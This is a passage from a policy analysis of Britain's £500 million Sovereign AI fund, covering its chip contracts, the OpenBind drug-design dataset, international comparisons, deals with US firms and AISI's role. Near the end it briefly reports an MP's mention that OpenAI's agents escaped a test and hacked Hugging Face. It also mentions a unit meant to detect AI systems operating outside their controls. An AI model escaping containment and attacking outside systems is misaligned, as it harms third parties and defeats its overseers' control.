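The government had expected to award the first contracts in the summer but announced them on 6 December, in the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026). Fractile, OLIX and Lumai share £146.8 million, though the government has not disclosed how much each will get. The total is about two-thirds of the cost of the whole Isambard-AI facility, which the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK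 Sovereign AI fund* puts at £225 million.

All this hardware is for inference, which means running a trained model. Inference is a sensible first market for a new company because it accounts for a growing share of demand and a specialised chip can do it with less electricity. Lumai, which grew out of research at the University of Oxford, uses light for some of the calculations that other chips do with electrons.

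If the chips miss the benchmark, the first stage of the supercomputer could open late or with much less capacity. The taxpayer will not pay for those chips if the December contracts keep the condition in Narayan's letter, but if the companies receive money earlier, some of it could be lost.

A chip could also pass the benchmark and still be of little use to researchers. Business Quarter notes that wider adoption will depend on software, reliability and manufacturing capacity. Most AI researchers write their programs for Nvidia's chips, and may not want to rewrite them for a machine that few other places have. Nvidia's products will also improve before 2028, so a benchmark that looked demanding in 2026 may look less demanding by then. Buying from three companies reduces the risk that one failure will end the project, but all three are trying something new.

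### The state as shareholder and customer

The Sovereign AI Fund already owns shares in Fractile and OLIX, two of the three sellers. It announced its investment in Fractile less than four weeks before the government announced the contracts.

This overlap is deliberate. The hardware plan describes a route in which the fund invests in chip companies, a public laboratory tests their products and AIRR then installs them. A reasonable argument for this is that a large government order makes a chip company more valuable, and if the state also owns shares, the taxpayer gets a little of that gain. Lumai won a contract without an announced investment from the fund, which suggests that selling shares to the state was not a condition of the contract.

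However, the arrangement makes it harder to judge either decision. A government contract can raise the value of the fund's shares even if no private customer wants the chip. Officials may also find it awkward to reject hardware from a company that ministers have called a national success. Sales to private customers would be better evidence, especially if those customers had first tried the chips in AIRR.

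The investment and the purchase at least seem to come from different parts of government. The business department led the announcement of the contracts, while the Cabinet Office has led on the fund's recent investments. This separation offers some protection if the people buying the chips are free to ignore what the fund owns.

### OpenBind and the data for drug design

The unit's first project was a dataset from OpenBind, a consortium that records how proteins and ligands fit together. A ligand is a molecule that attaches to a protein, and many drugs are small ligands that change what a protein does in the body. The useful data are the three-dimensional positions of the protein and ligand when joined, and how tightly they bind.

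AI has already made great progress on the related problem of predicting the shapes of proteins. DeepMind trained AlphaFold to do this using the Protein Data Bank, a public collection that scientists had built up over decades. There is much less public data on proteins bound to possible drugs. Drug companies keep most of their results private. Laboratories also measure binding in different ways, and they are more likely to publish results for a molecule that works than for one that fails, although a model needs examples of both.

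OpenBind plans to produce the missing data in bulk. Diamond Light Source, the national facility in Oxfordshire that leads the consortium, accelerates electrons to produce very bright X-rays. The basic method has four steps:

1. Chemists make a set of candidate molecules, with machines doing much of the repetitive work.
2. They soak crystals of a protein in each molecule.
3. An X-ray beam passes through the crystal and scatters, and the pattern shows where the atoms are.
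4. Separate tests measure how strongly the molecule binds.

Researchers can then train a model on the results and use its predictions to choose the next molecules to test. This should be more useful than repeating experiments on similar compounds, because the team can look for cases the model gets wrong.

The unit contributed £8 million in what DSIT calls seed investment to OpenBind, which is meant to create the world's largest open dataset of its kind. The contribution was less than 2 per cent of the unit's original budget. There is little public evidence of results yet. In January 2026 the UK government still described OpenBind as an example of the data projects in which the unit had started investing. A good test would be whether models trained on the new data make better predictions about proteins outside their training data.

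Drug companies anywhere can use the open dataset, so OpenBind does not give Britain exclusive control. DSIT nevertheless says the project will secure "sovereign leadership" in drug discovery. The best argument for this is that British scientists will decide what to measure and learn how to run such a project. Open data also tend to be more valuable to science as a whole, and £8 million is little to spend if the dataset helps drug design nearly as much as the Protein Data Bank helped AlphaFold.

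### Other data and research programmes

The National Data Library has over £100 million to make public sector data easier to use. It publishes guidance on preparing government datasets for AI and asks researchers and companies which data they need. By early December, the unit had not announced giving any company access to a public dataset. A planned National AI Data Facility beside Isambard-AI could help by letting researchers use large or sensitive datasets on the computer without sending them across the country.

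The AI for Science Strategy, which DSIT launched in November 2025 with up to £137 million, overlaps more clearly with the unit's work. Its first mission is to speed up drug development, which is also OpenBind's purpose. But the strategy sets the priorities for the scientific missions that get time on AIRR, so the projects it supports share its limited computing capacity with the unit's companies.

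UKRI affects the unit mostly through infrastructure. It helped pay for Zenith and is building a library of real research tasks for testing computers. The library matters to new chip companies because a government buyer that tests only for the strengths of existing GPUs could reject a different design before finding out what it does well. Innovate UK, part of UKRI, works more directly with start-ups. techUK reported in 2025 that the unit would work with Innovate UK and the British Business Bank to support promising companies.

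ARIA, the agency for high-risk research, has closer practical links. It set up the Scaling Inference Lab, where companies test new chips on real AI tasks, and the hardware plan commits the fund to working with the lab to find products that AIRR could use. The lab was already testing British hardware this way by December, when the Cabinet Office announced £25 million to expand it. The lab could give the fund useful technical advice, because a small team of investors can't easily check a chip company's performance claims by itself.

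ARIA also runs the Encode Fellowship with the investment firm Pillar VC. The fellowship places AI specialists in British laboratories for a year, and in 2025 the unit was looking to expand it.

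## Is £500 million enough, and how does the fund fit with AI safety?

Whether £500 million is enough depends on what ministers want it to achieve, and they have been vague about that. "Sovereign AI" can mean training a British frontier model, for which the sum is far too little; holding a part of the supply chain that other countries need, which it is unlikely to secure; or growing AI companies that stay in Britain, for which it is a respectable amount.

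### A British frontier model

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to about $740 billion of combined capital spending in 2026, based on figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). At that rate, they would spend the equivalent of the whole fund, about $675 million, every eight hours. The fund is also too small to buy Britain a significant stake in a leading lab. In April, Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* put OpenAI's valuation at $852 billion and Anthropic's at $380 billion, so the whole fund would have bought less than 0.1 per cent of OpenAI or less than 0.2 per cent of Anthropic.

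Wise told critics who call the investments too small that they can change the course of a company, Tech.eu reported. That is fair for a young start-up, but it doesn't apply to training frontier models, and the unit's own strategy rules out trying to outspend larger economies. In July, Kendall made the unit's aims less clear by telling MPs that she would like sovereign capability in frontier models as well as in chips and computing power, according to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, in Beyond the Vote's *Science, innovation and technology Committee*. The project in the portfolio closest to a sovereign frontier model is probably Lumen Sovereign, which Cosine is developing with public computing time, according to the law firm DWF.

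The case for a British model got stronger that summer. The US government put export controls on Anthropic's newest models, which effectively barred anyone who wasn't American from using them, and limited OpenAI's latest models to a small group of approved American organisations, according to Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*. Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4* (2026) reported that the limit on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 lasted twelve days. Most organisations could manage that long without a new model, but Britain had no say in how long the limit would last.

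Robert Trager and Amro Awad of the University of Oxford briefed MPs on this risk the same month. They estimate that the UK hosts about 4 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1 per cent, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). They want Britain to develop frontier AI with countries such as Canada, France, Japan and South Korea, in a consortium like CERN or Airbus. This is the only route to a partly British frontier model that looks remotely affordable. But Airbus took about thirty years to catch up with Boeing, and AI models go out of date in months.

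### A part that other countries need

No country makes all of its own AI. According to Wise's interview with the Anglofuturism podcast, it takes 35 countries to produce a single token, a small chunk of a chatbot's text. The unit hopes to make Britain indispensable to the others.

The obvious model is ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines used to print the most advanced chips. ASML gives the Netherlands a say in who gets those machines. But the Dutch government restricted ASML's sales to China largely under American pressure, so a small country with a vital company still isn't free to do as it likes.

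Onwurah's committee calls this approach "sovereignty as leverage", and argued in July that the American restrictions had shown its weakness. The committee is right about Britain's current position, since ministers had nothing comparable to withhold in return. Its case against the plan itself is less conclusive, because Fractile, OLIX and the other companies that might provide such leverage are still at an early stage.

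The fund can help start a company like Arm, but it could not afford to keep one in British ownership. Japan's SoftBank bought Arm, the Cambridge chip designer that Sovereign AI cites as a British success, in 2016 for about £24 billion, nearly 50 times the size of the fund.

### Companies that stay in Britain

UK AI start-ups raised £6 billion of venture capital in 2025 and over £3 billion more in the first three months of 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government's £500m sovereign AI fund bids to commercialise research* (2026). If the unit spent its £500 million evenly over four years, it would spend £125 million a year, or about 2 per cent of the 2025 total.

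The £500 million could still matter if it went where money was scarce, but the fund mostly makes early investments of up to £10 million, while the science committee found the worst shortage in later-stage capital, according to Pinsent Masons' *Tech sovereignty*. Companies that need hundreds of millions look abroad, and their work is often commercialised there. Alex DePledge, the chancellor's entrepreneurship adviser, makes much the same diagnosis in support of the fund, calling it a "scale problem", not a talent problem, in The Executive Magazine's *Britain bets £500M on its own AI future*.

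Wise answers that the fund will introduce its companies to the best investors in the world and give them a "hotline" to the British Business Bank. The hotline is more useful for sovereignty, because an introduction to a Californian investor may speed up the move abroad that the fund exists to prevent. Neither would stop a foreign takeover. In a March debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), Onwurah argued for government purchasing as well as investment to keep defence companies from leaving for America. A reliable customer at home gives a company a good reason to stay, but a takeover offer worth billions can usually outweigh it.

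### Spreading thin and picking winners

European Business Magazine's *The UK Just Launched a £500m AI Fund* warned in April that the fund could spread its money too thinly to make a difference. By December the fund had backed at least 14 companies, in fields as varied as chips, microbes and simulated battlefields. Jonny Williams of the software company Red Hat had a related worry about start-ups and departments each rebuilding the same basic tools. He told Shannon Williams (2026), in *Experts react to UK £500 million sovereign AI unit*, that shared, open foundations, the kind of software Red Hat sells, should come first.

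The unit replies that it concentrates "every pound" where Britain is already strong, but its list of priorities is too long for that to be very convincing. A better defence is that most start-ups fail, so a venture fund needs many investments for a few successes to cover the losses. That approach suits the aim of earning taxpayers a return, but control of one vital technology might require a large holding in a single company.

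Kendall presented the fund as a way to back "British winners", according to City AM's *UK launches £500m Sovereign AI fund as Kendall backs 'British winners'*. The usual objection to such policies is that officials know less than private investors and find it harder to drop a failing company. Michael Gaffney, a spokesman for the fund, told EMEA Finance that not every company would succeed and that professional investors choose the companies on technical merit, commercial potential and strategic relevance. But if the fund only joins rounds that private investors already like, it is mostly backing companies those investors have chosen.

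### Sixty million pounds for basic research

In June 2026 the government put £60 million into AI labs at Oxford and University College London (UCL). *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost* (Saran, 2026) presented the grant as an admission that Britain can't beat the big technology companies with cash and computing power.

The labs are meant to produce new ideas. A method that trained good models with a hundredth of the computing would do more for Britain's position than many £10 million shareholdings, and universities can work on it for years without pleasing investors. But academics publish their results, and American companies can hire them. Fewer than half of Britain's top AI academics stay in the country, according to EMEA Finance. The fund and the labs depend on each other more than the separate announcements suggest, since a researcher with a new method needs a British company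 to take it to, and the fund aims to back new kinds of model that don't need budgets as large as American companies have.

### What other governments are buying

Other governments are mostly funding computing power or a favoured developer. The amounts below come from different years and are not strictly comparable.

| Programme | Money | Instrument | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, Sovereign AI Unit | About £500 million, before the October 2026 additions | Small shareholdings, computing time, contracts and grants | Companies that lead in chosen fields |
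| India, IndiaAI Mission (2024) | ₹10,372 crore over five years, about £1 billion | Subsidised GPUs and support for model developers | Cheap computing and models for Indian languages |
| Canada, Sovereign AI Compute Strategy (2024) | C$2 billion, about £1.1 billion | Public supercomputers, data centre support and help with computing bills | Capacity on Canadian soil |
| France, backing for Mistral | An undisclosed part of a €1.7 billion round in 2025 | Shares held by the state bank, Bpifrance | A national developer of general-purpose models |
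| EU, AI gigafactories (2026) | About €30 billion for seven sites, including private money | Very large computing centres | Capacity to train frontier models in Europe |

The EU figure comes from Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). Canada's and India's programmes are largely for computing, so Britain's spending looks less meagre beside theirs once the £1 billion-plus expansion of AIRR is included. Britain is unusual in buying small stakes in many young companies. France is the closest comparison, but its approach depends far more on the success of one company.

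None of these programmes ends a country's dependence on the global supply chain. Fortune (2025) pointed out that the French and Indian efforts depend on foreign-made technology, although their governments promise autonomy. The gigafactories will also need imported chips, so they may give Europe more control over who uses the computers than over who can supply them.

### The agreements with American companies

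While building up the unit, the government also signed agreements with the companies it wants to depend on less. It reached non-binding understandings with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI that July, and agreed a partnership with Google DeepMind in December. In September 2025, Nvidia pledged £2 billion for British AI start-ups, four times the size of the fund. That month, Britain and the US also signed the Tech Prosperity Deal, a non-binding agreement to cooperate on AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy, alongside many American investment pledges.

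Several of those promises have not held up well:

- **Tech Prosperity Deal:** Washington suspended talks on carrying it out in December 2025, during a wider trade dispute.
- **Stargate UK:** OpenAI, Nvidia and the British data centre company Nscale planned to run OpenAI's models on British soil. OpenAI put the project on hold in April 2026, and European Business Magazine's headline on the fund's launch described it as having "walked away" days before.
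- **Loughton data centre:** Microsoft had agreed to rent computing capacity from Nscale at this planned site in Essex but pulled out in October 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions* (2026). Nscale still intends to build the £2 billion centre, though the site may not get grid power until the 2030s, as Ingham (2026), in *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre*, reported.

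The case that such agreements complement the unit is practical. Lord Leong, a government whip in the House of Lords, argued that Britain needs the most capable models for its economy and must work with the companies that make them (Leong 2025; the letter's date is evidently an error for 2026). He described the unit's mission as being able to "access, influence and, where necessary, control" critical AI. On this view, the agreements provide access while the fund works towards control. The Tony Blair Institute also expects frontier development to stay in a few hands and doubts that countries should try to do everything at home.

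The case against such partnerships is that the UK can come to depend on foreign suppliers. Awad warns that foreign cloud companies operate most of the computing on British soil, so they or their governments could disable the servers from abroad. The Bennett School (2025) at Cambridge sensibly suggests judging a partnership by whether it builds long-term domestic capacity as well as supplying technology today.

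The new AI Biosecurity Lab announced in the October Budget is a hard case for that test. It will get £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to HM Treasury. The credits could help British scientists do work they couldn't otherwise afford. But they probably cost the companies much less than £200 million to provide, and a lab that builds its methods around two American suppliers will find it harder to leave them. The agreement would complement sovereignty much better if the lab's tools also ran on models hosted in Britain.

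### How will anyone know if it worked?

Onwurah's committee asked the government to define sovereign AI capability, assess how much of it Britain has and explain how to track it. Kendall (2025) replied in December with a list of spending and a general definition about having what the UK needs to become a global leader in AI. She gave no measure of success for the unit. Her letter was much more specific about life sciences, where the department counts stock market listings and companies worth over £10 billion. It also described another £500 million programme, run by UKRI, which aims to attract £1.5 billion of private money.

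The government has cited national security as a reason for not listing the capabilities it wants. The committee responded, in comments quoted by Pinsent Masons, that secrecy probably hides little from Russia or China but is "leaving UK tech companies in the dark". Gaffney also declined to set a target for how many companies the fund should back. That is more defensible, because a target would encourage the fund to make weak investments to reach it.

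Financial returns will take up to a decade to become clear. A better early test would compare the companies that got support with similar ones that applied but were unsuccessful. Over 200 applied for computing time, so the unit already has candidates for a comparison group. It could publish how many in each group were still run from Britain after five years, how much they had raised and who owned them. Without such a comparison, the unit could take credit for successes that would have happened anyway.

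### How the unit compares with AISI

In a sense, the unit has taken up the job of building British AI, which AISI's predecessor dropped. AISI tests models from any country, whether their developers keep them private or release them, and shares its findings with allies, according to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament. The unit, by contrast, wants particular companies to succeed.

AISI's predecessor started with £100 million, a fifth of the unit's original budget. The October 2026 Budget gave AISI a further £120 million and the fund £60 million for equity. AISI has over 100 technical staff and spends much of its money on its own research. The unit has a small investment team, and most of its budget is meant for other organisations. There is no well-known case of anyone moving between AISI and the unit.

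The fund and AISI do exchange advice. At the launch, Wise told Transformer that the fund could ask AISI what it thought of companies, and Narayan hoped that AISI would help with due diligence. This is an advantage, since few venture investors can consult a government lab that studies the world's most capable models.

AISI has less formal power than its reputation suggests. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) stresses that AISI is not a regulator and depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. The MPs identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of any legal right to test models or power to halt a release. According to Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026), the Budget added a £40 million National Agentic Security Unit to detect AI systems operating outside their intended controls. The unit adds technical capability but doesn't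 supply the missing legal powers.

The fund can impose rules on the companies it backs by writing them into contracts. Without a new law, it could require a company to let AISI test a powerful model before release. Its published criteria include no such requirement, so any safety conditions would have to be in private agreements.

The fund treats safety as an area for investment, with "Trust, Safety & Assurance" among its priorities. Sovereign AI argues that Britain can "define the conditions under which models are trusted" without building every model. There is a decent commercial case for this, as the business committee also thinks Britain could lead the world in exporting AI assurance, meaning services that check whether AI systems work safely. However, the fund's known equity investments have so far gone elsewhere.

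### Leverage, a race or a conflict of interest?

Safety researchers and campaign groups have published little about the unit, so this section relies mostly on what they have written about AISI and access to frontier AI. Trager's argument for a consortium is the clearest case for national capability. A country with its own computing and engineers has more to bargain with when governments negotiate rules and can check companies' claims itself, so business and safety would support each other.

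Others argue for regulation. ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, wants AISI to become an independent regulator with the power to enforce safety standards. According to Westminster Brief, an MP made a similar argument in May, saying that voluntary commitments were insufficient given warnings about existential risk. The minister replied that existing rules already cover AI where people use it. In a passage quoted by Fleetwood (2026), Wise acknowledged the more radical view that sovereign AI should mean countries working together to "pause" development.

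A government that backs its own AI companies risks fuelling a race, because it gives other governments a reason to go faster and becomes less willing to slow those companies down. The fund is too small to speed up frontier AI development much by itself. Ineffable Intelligence deserves more attention than the rest of the portfolio, because it is building systems that learn by interacting with their surroundings. A breakthrough there could have effects far out of proportion to the investment, so a safety condition would have been most useful in that deal.

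Conflicts of interest are a more immediate problem. Matt Clifford took a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, whose lab tests chips that the fund might back. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's September letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what would stop commercially valuable information from being shared. She also asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

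AISI's advice to the fund creates a similar difficulty. American labs let AISI examine unreleased models because they trust it with their secrets, and they could become more guarded if they thought its staff were also helping the state invest in competitors. AISI might also have to test a model from a company that the government partly owns, while ministers hope for a good result. The government could reduce both risks fairly easily by disclosing when AISI has advised on a deal and keeping those advisers out of any later tests of the company or its rivals.
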